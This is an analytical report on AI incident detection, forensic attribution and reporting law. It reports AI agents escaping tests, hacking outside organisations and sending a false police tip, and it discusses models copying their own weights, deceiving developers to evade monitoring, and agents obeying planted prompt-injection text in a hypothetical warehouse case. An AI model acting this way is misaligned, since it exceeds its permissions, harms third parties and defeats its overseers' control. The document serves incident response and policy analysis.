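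For that comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 390 comparable applicants from each group. If ten comparable applicants a week come from the district, collecting the data would take about nine months, and the lender would find the gap only if somebody had decided to record where applicants live and check for one. Meanwhile, the servers would run normally, and the security team would have no reason to look at them.

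Such cases are more likely to be discovered through a complaint, an audit, a lawsuit or a journalist. These routes are slow, and each depends on somebody suspecting something is wrong. An applicant who doesn't get a loan usually can't find out what happened to other people's applications.

Staff can also notice a side effect of an incident before they notice the behaviour that caused it. OpenAI's investigation of 5 July started with an outage. In the Japanese institute's scenario about free returns, the warehouse fills with parcels. An unexpectedly large cloud bill or a surge in orders for one product could be the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and neither would normally go to the security team.

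### How many cases are "many"

The Japan AI Safety Institute's phrase "many cases" needs outside evidence to support it. The cases above show that the pattern is real. ROME fits the institute's description almost perfectly, from the first security alert to the analysis that pointed to the model. The Hugging Face intrusion also fits, although the victim suspected an AI agent within days and still had no reason to think of a malfunctioning test. In the counterexamples, the developers learned what had happened by examining records after the event. These are Anthropic's four intrusions, the police tip and the further cases that OpenAI found when it reviewed its models' activity after the Hugging Face intrusion.

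A handful of cases from three developers can't establish what percentage of AI incidents are first detected as security incidents. The cases come from companies that train or test very capable agents, and most are events the companies considered serious enough to publish. A bank with a customer-service chatbot will have a different mix of incidents.

Even a much larger collection of known incidents would be misleading, because it would leave out the incidents that nobody detected. Suppose a group of companies has 100 AI incidents in a year, of which 40 leave traces that security tools could pick up. The tools catch 20 of those 40, and complaints and audits reveal 6 of the other 60. The companies then know about 26 incidents, 77% of which they found through security alerts. Their staff could truthfully report that most of the AI incidents they had seen were first detected as cybersecurity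 incidents, although security tools had caught only a fifth of all the incidents.

Collections of press reports have the opposite bias. The 169 incidents in Brennen's guidebook came from the media, which are better at finding people who have suffered harm than at finding firewall alerts that a company dealt with quietly. A count based on such reports would understate how common security alerts are.

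The institute's wording also makes its claim safer, because it refers to detection "through conventional incident response detection processes". Those processes are designed to find cybersecurity incidents, so whatever they find will look like one at first. The claim is close to a description of a security operations centre's job, but it is a useful reminder for analysts to consider an AI cause when an alert makes no sense. It is much less certain when applied to all AI incidents.

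It also assumes that an organisation has working detection. The institute itself cites a 2024 survey of small and medium-sized Japanese companies in which few had set up emergency response systems and procedures for security incidents. In a company without them, alerts may go unread, and a customer could well be the first to notice a misbehaving agent.

Many incidents involving agents that can run code and use networks seem to be first detected as security incidents, at least where somebody monitors the networks. This is probably not true of chatbots that only talk or models that score or rank people. Companies are giving agents more and more access, so the number that can run code and use networks is likely to grow.

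Developers may come to rely less on security alerts. OpenAI is putting far more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block behaviour like that in its hacking incidents. If these tools work, the first warning inside an AI company will more often come from monitoring the model than from a security alert. A company that another developer's agent breaks into will still have only its own logs. Hugging Face, for example, could not read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

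## How investigators establish that an AI system was the cause

To show that an AI system caused an incident, investigators have to connect something the system did to the event that prompted the investigation, and then work out why the system did it. With good logs, they can make that connection in an afternoon. Working out why usually takes longer, because planted text, a wrong setting and the model's own tendencies can all lead to the same action.

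In a warehouse scenario from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Company A develops a model, Company B supplies an agent built on it, and Company C, a manufacturer, uses the agent, which ships goods one night without approval. The institute gives few technical details, so the numbers and log entries in the example below are hypothetical.

### Saving the evidence

The first step is to stop the damage without destroying the evidence. Microsoft recommends containing an incident while still investigating its cause. Company C could take away the agent's permission to place orders and change nothing else. Reinstalling the agent would also stop the shipments, but might erase the documents and notes the agent was working from.

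Staff then copy anything that could disappear. *Incident Response*, a reading list for responders by kkmookhey, names records of the agent's searches and its use of outside tools, system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before each task), and snapshots of embeddings (the numerical form in which a system stores documents so that it can search them). Company C would also want the exact version of the model and its own copies of the outside reports, because whoever planted an instruction in a report could later remove it.

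Some of this evidence may be unavailable because many AI systems keep few logs, delete them early and anonymise what users type. Microsoft points out that these privacy measures leave investigators with less evidence. A company has to decide in advance how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation. It might keep full records whenever an agent moves goods or money, but only brief records of private conversations.

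Investigators must also be able to trust the records. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies in a self-assessment whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their artifacts, or only say they had found no evidence of tampering. The same question applies to logs, especially if the suspected agent could write to them. Keeping a copy of the logs where the agent has no access solves most of the problem.

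Saul (2026), the Amazon responder, recommends that before anything goes wrong, organisations catalogue every account, key and role their software uses. With such a catalogue, Company C would know at once whether the login behind the order belonged only to the agent. If several programs share a login, as at OpenAI, the login alone is weak evidence of which one acted.

### Rival explanations

At least four explanations fit the shipment. An outsider might have placed the order with a stolen password. Someone might have entered the wrong stock levels, and those settings triggered the order. The agent might have followed instructions planted in text it read, or it might have acted without any instruction to ship. Investigators should write down these explanations before they start, because people tend to look for evidence of the first one they think of.

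| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker with stolen access | An order from the agent's account, but no matching step in the agent's own log | The agent's log contains the exact order |
| Misconfiguration | A wrong setting, and ordinary software that places the same order under it | The order still goes out after staff correct the setting |
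| Prompt injection | Text calling for a shipment in something the agent read before it placed the order | The agent places the order just as often without the text |
| Uninstructed behaviour | The order in the agent's log, and no instruction to ship in anything it read | A hidden instruction turns up in a document, a tool's reply or the agent's stored memory |

An incident can have more than one explanation. In the intrusions that Anthropic found in its transcripts, a misconfiguration explains how the models could reach the internet but not why they attacked. Investigators therefore need to ask separately what made an action possible and what prompted it.

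### Matching the alert to the agent

Investigators can start by comparing the times of the security alerts with the times when the agent was working. A match is stronger evidence if the agent works less often. Suppose there were eight separate alerts, all while the agent was working. If the agent works only 10% of the time, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. If it works 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9^8, or about 43%, so the match is almost no evidence that the agent caused the alerts.

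Even the first result doesn't rule out another program on the same schedule, such as a nightly backup. A burst of alerts from one cause should also count only once, because the calculation assumes the alerts are independent.

An identifier that appears in both sets of records is much better evidence than a matching time. If the warehouse system received order 48213 and the agent's log contains a call to the shipping tool with the same number, the agent almost certainly placed the order. ROME's developers also used logged tool calls to confirm what the matching times had suggested.

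If the agent's log has no such call, it is more likely that an outsider used a stolen password. But the log might be incomplete, so investigators should check whether it contains the agent's legitimate orders from the same night.

### Looking for planted instructions

Once investigators know that the agent placed the order, they have to review what it had read. Security software is of limited help. The *AI Incident Response Playbook*, from the consultancy RockCyber, lists prompt injection among the attacks that don't leave the traces detection software looks for. The attacker doesn't need to break in, and the agent's connection to a website it visits every day looks normal.

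Investigators have to search more than the last document the agent read, because an instruction could be in a tool's reply or in a note the agent saved to its memory weeks earlier. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends tracking which data a system has accessed, so that investigators can distinguish an attack through the data from an attack on the model.

Agents ignore many of the instructions they read, so the presence of suspicious text doesn't prove that the agent obeyed it. Investigators can test this by replaying the task in an isolated copy of the system, with the same model version, system prompt and memory but a dummy shipping tool. They might run it 20 times with the original report and 20 times with the planted sentence removed. If the agent places the order in eight of the first 20 runs and none of the others, the planted sentence is very probably the cause. If the sentence made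 no difference, the chance of all eight orders falling in the runs that included it would be about one in 600.

If the agent never places the order in either set of runs, the result is inconclusive. The behaviour may be rare, Company A may have updated the model since, or an outside service may have returned something different that night.

A model can also contain a backdoor, in which case everything the agent read could look harmless. The G7 countries propose a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of a system's parts that includes cryptographic hashes (fingerprints that change if a file does). Company C could compare the hash of its model with Company A's to check whether somebody had altered the model after release, but this wouldn't detect a backdoor that entered during training.

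### Assigning a cause

Investigators may never find a single cause. Microsoft warns that harmful behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and what the user typed. It says a response process has to cope with this ambiguity "rather than stalling until certainty arrives". At the warehouse, the planted text prompted the order, but the agent also had permission to ship goods without approval, and the model treated a sentence in a report as a command. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the shipment.

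A useful finding therefore gives a level of confidence for each claim. Company C might conclude that the agent certainly placed the order, that the planted text very probably caused it, and that nobody knows who wrote the text. Findings should also be open to correction. In September, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that both companies' incidents had gone further than the companies first disclosed.

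### When the suppliers disagree

In the institute's scenario, Company C has so little information about its AI that the investigation stalls at the start, and staff resort to interviewing the suppliers. Company A says the model is normal, and Company B says the command was unexpected. Both answers can be true, but neither shows whether an attacker or the model was behind the command. A normal model can obey planted text, and Company B would not have expected the command in either case.

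The evidence that would show whether an AI system caused an incident may be spread over several companies. If one of three companies deletes its agent logs after seven days, and the three spend ten days arguing about whose problem the incident is, nobody will be able to finish the investigation.

The scenario with mislabelled training data is worse in this respect. Company D insists that its base model has no issues, while Company E, which adapted the model, has no further training logs. Company E should have made those records during training, so even a fast response to the incident couldn't recover them.

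Companies involved in an AI failure blame one another often enough that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, published a framework for dividing up responsibility. In CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. This can happen without anyone lying, because each company knows its own part best and has a financial reason to stop looking once that part seems fine.

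Contracts can help by requiring suppliers to keep specified logs for a set period and hand them over within a day or so, before anyone discusses fault. The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes common data formats and a shared protocol for what to isolate and how to recover. Without these, Company C might receive three sets of logs that it can't combine.

An outside investigator is another option. In their October guidance, the US agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors, but people disagree about who is qualified. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. A case like the warehouse needs both kinds of expertise,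 because incident response firms know how to preserve evidence and AI evaluators know how models behave.

### Observability and controllability

The institute would assess AI systems on two measures. *Observability* is how well people can monitor the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow in real time. *Controllability* is how much they can limit the impact of its autonomous behaviour, depending on the situation. Observability corresponds to detection and analysis in the ordinary response cycle, and controllability to containment, eradication and recovery.

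The measures combine in four ways:

| Combination | The institute's name for it | What a responder at the warehouse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither observable nor controllable | Unmanaged situation | Discover the missing goods, phone the carrier and ask the suppliers for help |
| Observable but not controllable | Limited control | Watch the agent follow the planted text, save the records and warn the carrier |
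| Controllable but not observable | Limited observation | Shut down the whole agent, because nobody can tell which part is at fault |
| Observable and controllable | Ideal | Trace the order to one report, block both and let the other work continue |

If staff can either stop or observe an agent that can move goods or money, but not both, being able to stop it is safer. An unnecessary shutdown loses a night's production, while staff who can only watch may lose the goods. Over time, however, observation matters more, because a company that can't find the cause of an incident will have to keep shutting the agent down or accept that the incident may happen again.

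The institute gives no scale for either measure, but a company could test both in a drill by timing how long staff take to name the last document the agent read before an order, and counting how many unrelated functions they have to stop to block it.

To improve controllability, the institute suggests ways to switch to another version of a model, cut off a single outside service, and operate a separate control interface that keeps working when the AI fails. The agent must not have access to this interface, or it could disable it when misbehaving.

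The institute wants AI to do much of the investigating. Its proposed "AI as an Incident Judge" would look up how the system is built, infer the cause of an anomaly and choose the smallest containment measure that would work. In the successful version of the warehouse scenario, an incident-response AI finds the planted command.

The judge has to read the same planted text as the agent. If that text fooled the agent, similar text might fool the judge, which could then switch things off. The institute would limit containment to a registry of predefined measures. This reduces the damage a hijacked judge could do, but the judge could still reach wrong conclusions.

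US agencies are more cautious. According to Johnson, they warn in their guidance against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. This advice is hard to follow at scale. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because there is too much data for people to read. At least for establishing the cause of an incident, a reasonable compromise is to have AI search the logs and a person check the passages it cites before anyone accepts the finding.

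### What the response guides add

According to RockCyber, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) keeps NIST's response cycle and adapts each phase. It adds playbooks for particular attacks, such as training data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) explains that traditional playbooks were not written for AI systems that act with increasing independence, including agents that need no human supervision.

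OWASP, a software security non-profit, released its GenAI Incident Response Guide in July 2025. The guide covers generative AI, so a lender whose scoring model discriminates would need other guidance. State of AI's *The AI Incident Response Playbook* lists the OWASP, CoSAI and NIST guides as the three main frameworks, but says none was designed for a company of 200 to 500 people without its own response team.

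Microsoft mainly adds new signals to monitor and a staged repair. Besides logins and network traffic, it recommends watching for unusual outputs, sudden increases in user reports and changes in content filters' confidence scores. It also wants companies to rotate responders and schedule breaks for them, because they may have to read violent or exploitative material for days.

NIST, NSA and CISA focus on containing capable agents. They recommend giving agents only the access a task requires, restricting communication between agents, and looking for places where an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which prevents an agent from leaving notes for the next one. Discarding a machine after each task can destroy evidence, so operators should save its logs first.

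The guides also differ on which events count. CoSAI focuses mainly on attacks, so its guide covers the warehouse shipment. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude the shipment from control incidents because an attacker planted the instruction. Microsoft avoids a single definition and adds new categories to the existing ones, including content safety violations, manipulation of models and misuse through ordinary language. Its categories can cover both an attack on a model and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice unprompted.

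Practitioners have noticed the lack of agreement. *Preparing IR for AI Incidents with Gerard Johansen* divides incidents into attackers' use of AI, attacks on AI, and incidents that arise inside the organisation. The slides for the talk, published by Antisyphon (2026), list "No real concrete definition" as one of the challenges. Johansen advises organisations to establish a clear definition themselves, which is sensible as long as it doesn't leave gaps between their AI and security response plans. A company that used the US definition for its AI plan would have to make sure its security plan covered the warehouse.

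### What changes with the label

If Company C treats the shipment only as a cybersecurity incident, it will probably change passwords, look for malware and restore the ordering software. None of this stops the agent from obeying text in reports. In an AI incident, the company also has to contain the agent's behaviour, and Microsoft divides that work into three stages. Within the first hour, staff block the known bad input or restrict access. They extend the measures to similar inputs over the next 24 hours and repair the underlying fault over the following days or weeks. Microsoft wants staff to have at least one containment measure they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't know the cause.

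Blocking the exact sentence in the report is a good first measure, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the sentence. A permanent fix might require a person to approve every large shipment.

The label also affects when the agent can return to service. After an ordinary software fault, one successful test is often enough. If the planted text had triggered the order in eight of 20 replays, ten clean replays after the repair would be good evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired agent would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of passing all ten. If the agent fails only rarely, ten clean replays are almost no evidence of a repair, and Company C would need many more tests with different wordings, followed by close monitoring after the restart.

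NIST, NSA and CISA make it a separate practice to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's experience in July supports this, because its agents were back on the internet a day after cyber evaluations resumed. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after staff have informed them of the risks. An executive can weigh a delay against the danger to outsiders, which an engineer with a deadline may be unable to do.

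More people need to know about an AI incident than about a security incident. For security incidents, CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain, for example, that US federal civilian agencies must notify CISA when their information is involved, even if a contractor runs the system. If the event is classified as an AI incident, Company C should also tell Companies A and B, because other customers' agents may be reading the same report or running the same model. For control incidents, the US agencies' voluntary practices also include sharing information publicly.

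When the cause is still unclear, the safest course is to notify everyone who would need to know about either an AI incident or a cybersecurity incident, and to correct the details later. A company that waits to confirm the cause may leave others exposed for weeks.

### Companies on the receiving end

An AI incident can also hurt a company that has no contract with the developer and doesn't use its AI. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US guidance "leaves victims dangerously exposed".

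The criticism is largely right about power, but the agencies did consider victims. The guidance recommends that organisations create channels for affected third parties to report control incidents and provide information, and one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. However, it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and because it is voluntary, a victim can't use it to demand a developer's logs.

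A reporting channel also helps only if the victim knows which developer to contact. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. Many victims may not even know that an AI was involved. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed over the summer that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites, and that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

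SANS asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. The most useful details to request are probably when the AI agent was active, which credentials it obtained, what it copied and where the copies are now. The victim needs these to close the entry point and warn its customers, and can use them before anyone knows why the agent attacked.

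A shared point of contact would help victims who can't identify the developer more than a separate channel at each AI company would. The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes an early warning network where organisations would exchange signs of anomalies, known weaknesses and countermeasures. The network would limit sharing to the necessary minimum and have a procedure for correcting false alarms. Members could use it to match one company's unexplained break-in with another's missing agent. OpenAI and Hugging Face made that connection only after OpenAI got in touch for a different reason.

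## How laws and international bodies define an AI incident

The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes an early warning network that companies would join voluntarily. Some laws require companies to report certain AI events, mostly defined by the harm they cause. The Japanese definition is based on behaviour, so an event can meet it long before the law requires a report.

### The OECD's four kinds of harm

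Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, proposed definitions for the OECD that governments could share. They drew on a survey of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
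- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These categories are broad. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation come under rights, and financial loss comes under property. An incident can happen before anyone uses the system, for instance if a company infringes copyright by training a model on somebody else's work.

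The definition also has no minimum amount of harm. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. If the user had to pay for the unwanted eggs, that financial loss would make the purchase an AI incident under a literal reading of the definition.

A *serious AI incident* must result in a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in the wording partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. They define an *AI disaster* as a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

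An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the four harms. Hazards include near misses and design faults that have not yet caused harm. If monitoring software blocks the warehouse agent's order before anything ships, the event is an AI incident under the Japanese definition but only a hazard under the OECD's.

The word "plausibly" excludes little. Almost any capable model could plausibly lead to some financial loss, so a law that required companies to report every hazard would have no obvious limit. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address, which was sensible for a document meant to give governments a common vocabulary.

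The AI Incident Database uses a looser test than the OECD. It accepts an event if somebody alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, later work added labels for how certain each causal claim is. A loose test suits a database because doubtful entries take editors little time and readers can judge them for themselves. A company could reasonably object to the same test if it had to report every allegation to a regulator and could be fined for missing one.

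### The EU AI Act's serious incident

Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious incident with the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. Under Article 3(49) of the final Act, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" counts as a *serious incident* if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly. These harms resemble those in the OECD's definition, but the differences could determine whether a company has to file a report.

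The first harm is death or serious harm to a person's health. The second is disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system causes a regional power cut that ends the next morning, its provider could argue that the disruption was reversible.

The third harm is an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require the infringement to be "serious", although the OECD does. Read literally, the Act would cover a single case in which an AI system unlawfully rejected a job applicant because of her ethnicity. Most biased decisions would fall under this category. The fourth harm is serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD also includes harm to communities.

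The words "directly or indirectly" matter because AI systems often advise people who then act. Suppose software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor relies on the result, and the patient dies untreated. The software indirectly led to the death, so the provider can't avoid reporting it merely because the doctor made the final decision.

The phrase "incident or malfunctioning" is less helpful, since the Act defines neither word. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the definition's vague and undefined terms. The European Commission's draft guidance broadly treats a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, such as when a system misreads scans it was built to read. The Act also covers incidents, so a system that performs as intended could still cause a serious incident. One example is a hiring system designed to favour graduates of certain universities,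 if the result is unlawful discrimination.

The Act can therefore cover discrimination that a provider foresaw and tolerated, which the Japanese definition leaves out.

The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. None seems to have appeared, so companies should treat the draft only as a good indication of the Commission's view.

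The reporting duty is in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and usually does not cover general chatbots. In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus. This law left Article 73's date unchanged but postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. The postponement appears to include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If so, the reporting duty will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

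The Omnibus also moved reporting for a defined class of providers from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The reporting periods did not change.

A provider has to report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. A response team might therefore have to delay repairs, but could restrict the system's permissions in the meantime.

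Some companies already report incidents under other EU laws. To limit duplication, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems who are subject to equivalent reporting rules to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A bank that already reports its computer outages under DORA would still have to consider the AI Act if its own credit model discriminated. The draft guidance also covers this overlap.

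### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025 and didn't depend on the postponed high-risk rules. It covers models that can be used in thousands of products, including many that aren't high-risk.

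The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for companies that sign it. It also adds a type of event, the serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of a model's weights or the model copying its own weights out. Signatories commit to making an initial report of such a breach within five days.

Article 3(49) has no such category. Copying the weights injures nobody by itself, and months might pass before anyone misuses them, if anyone ever does. A strict reader could therefore say the code goes further than the Act. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a regulator that waits for the first injury has lost its best chance to act. The code is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign it still has the duty in Article 55 but has more room to dispute whether a theft counts.

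Near misses have a much smaller role in the code. Signatories are supposed to include data on them in a serious incident report if they seem connected with the incident. For example, if a model tried to copy its weights 40 times and failed each time, this would not normally trigger a report. If the 41st attempt succeeded, the report should include the earlier failures.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports. The Commission made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a reassurance that companies will probably want their lawyers to check.

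### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*. Both apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's General Business Law, where the RAISE Act now sits, lists four kinds of event:

| Event | Does it require harm? |
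|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, to people or property |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Only the last of these depends on the model's conduct alone, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this clause determines whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

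A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Help with a weapon doesn't count if the information is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

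The amount of harm required varies widely. Loss of control qualifies if it causes any bodily injury, so if a frontier model escaped its developer's control while running a robot and the robot broke one person's finger, that could be enough, though the law doesn't define loss of control. The catastrophic-risk category normally involves far greater harm, but the wording leaves some doubt. If terrorists used a model's expert help to release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds but killed three, lawyers could argue about whether the catastrophic risk had "materialised".

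Suppose a model copies its own weights to a rented server and runs there for a week before anyone notices. It hurts nobody and never lies to its developer, who wasn't looking. This isn't a critical safety incident under either state's law, though most people would want the government to hear about it. A signatory to the EU code would have to report it within five days.

The version New York's legislature originally passed would probably have covered it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the earlier definition of a "safety incident", which included the escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". None of these required an injury, but they had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which that version defined as at least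 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When New York adopted California's definition instead, it lowered the number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic but dropped most of the events that counted without an injury.

The amended New York law requires developers to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer can correct the report later.

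Both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so imminent danger alone does not trigger it. For example, if a model takes control of a hospital's infusion pumps and staff unplug them before anyone is hurt, the event does not qualify because nobody was injured. The 24-hour rule mostly speeds up reports when someone has already been harmed and more people are in danger.

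According to New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer's incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer can write that in an hour, but the law doesn't require a root cause, a list of the systems affected or a promise to keep the logs, all of which an investigator would want.

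The new office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must register and send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that the public will also be able to report suspected incidents. DIGIT must review what developers send but can choose whether to review the public's reports.

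Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model on borrowed money would also have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not face those penalties if it failed to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* argues that a reporting duty is unenforceable in practice if it lacks any one of its essential elements, which include a deadline, an authority to report to and a sanction. By that test, New York can enforce its reporting duty only against large developers.

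State law is still changing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third, in Illinois, that also deals with incident reporting. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that alarm over the summer's rogue AI incidents led California's governor to order new safety rules, including a "kill switch" he had rejected in 2024.

### Who reports what, to whom and how fast

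The security laws NIS2 and DORA are useful for comparison because they may also require an AI event to be reported, whatever its cause. Deadlines in the table are for the first report unless otherwise noted.

| Law or code | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
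| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | For signatories, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
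| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| NIS2 | Significant incident affecting data or digital services | Medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors | National response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report about a month later |
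| DORA | Major ICT-related incident | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it; final report about a month later |

The security laws require much faster reporting. If an AI agent broke into a European bank and caused a major outage, the bank would have to tell its supervisor within a day. The agent's developer in California might not have to tell anybody, and if someone had been injured in a way that made the event reportable, the developer would normally have 15 days to report it. This is partly because a bank can see that its payment system is down, whereas a developer may need time to find out that its model was responsible.

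A provider in the EU has ten days to report a death but only two to report a failure of critical infrastructure. The deadline for infrastructure is probably shorter because a disruption can still spread while the authorities wait for a report, although a death may also be the first of several if a hundred hospitals use the same software. The ten days are a maximum, and providers are supposed to report a death immediately once they have established or suspect a causal link between it and the AI system.

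All six deadlines depend in some way on what the reporting company knows. This is fair, since nobody can report an event they haven't noticed, but a short deadline gives a company no incentive to look for incidents. Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after its model had sent it. If the tip had been reportable under a 72-hour rule, a report 75 days after the event would still have been on time. Rules on monitoring would do more to shorten that delay than cutting another day from the reporting deadline.

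### The case for waiting until somebody is hurt

One advantage of harm thresholds is that a company can train its staff to recognise a death or a hospital admission, and a court can decide without much difficulty whether one took place. It would be unfair to fine a developer for failing to report a "worrying tendency" that two experts might disagree about. A threshold also limits the number of reports, so the few officials who read them can spend their time on serious events.

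Harm is a less certain test than it seems, though, because even when a death is easy to establish, the company also has to decide whether its AI system led to it, perhaps indirectly. Investigators may take weeks to determine that, as they might if the doctor in the missed tumour case had also ignored other symptoms. Some events that come before any harm are much easier to identify, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. A legislature that wants clear rules can therefore base them on these events instead of waiting for injuries.

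A harm threshold delays a warning longer when the harm is rarer. Suppose an AI system in one hospital recommends a dangerous dose twice a week, nurses catch 99% of these errors, and every dose they miss seriously injures a patient. The chance of no injury in the first six months is about 59% (0.99^52). In that case, the regulator would have received no reports, although the nurses would have caught 52 dangerous doses.

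If 1,000 hospitals used the system, there would be about 20 injuries a week, and the regulator would learn of the fault within days from reports of harm alone. A duty to report near misses would add nearly 2,000 reports a week. Handling them at 15 minutes each would take a dozen full-time officials. The reports would mostly repeat the same information, though the first few could prevent some injuries.

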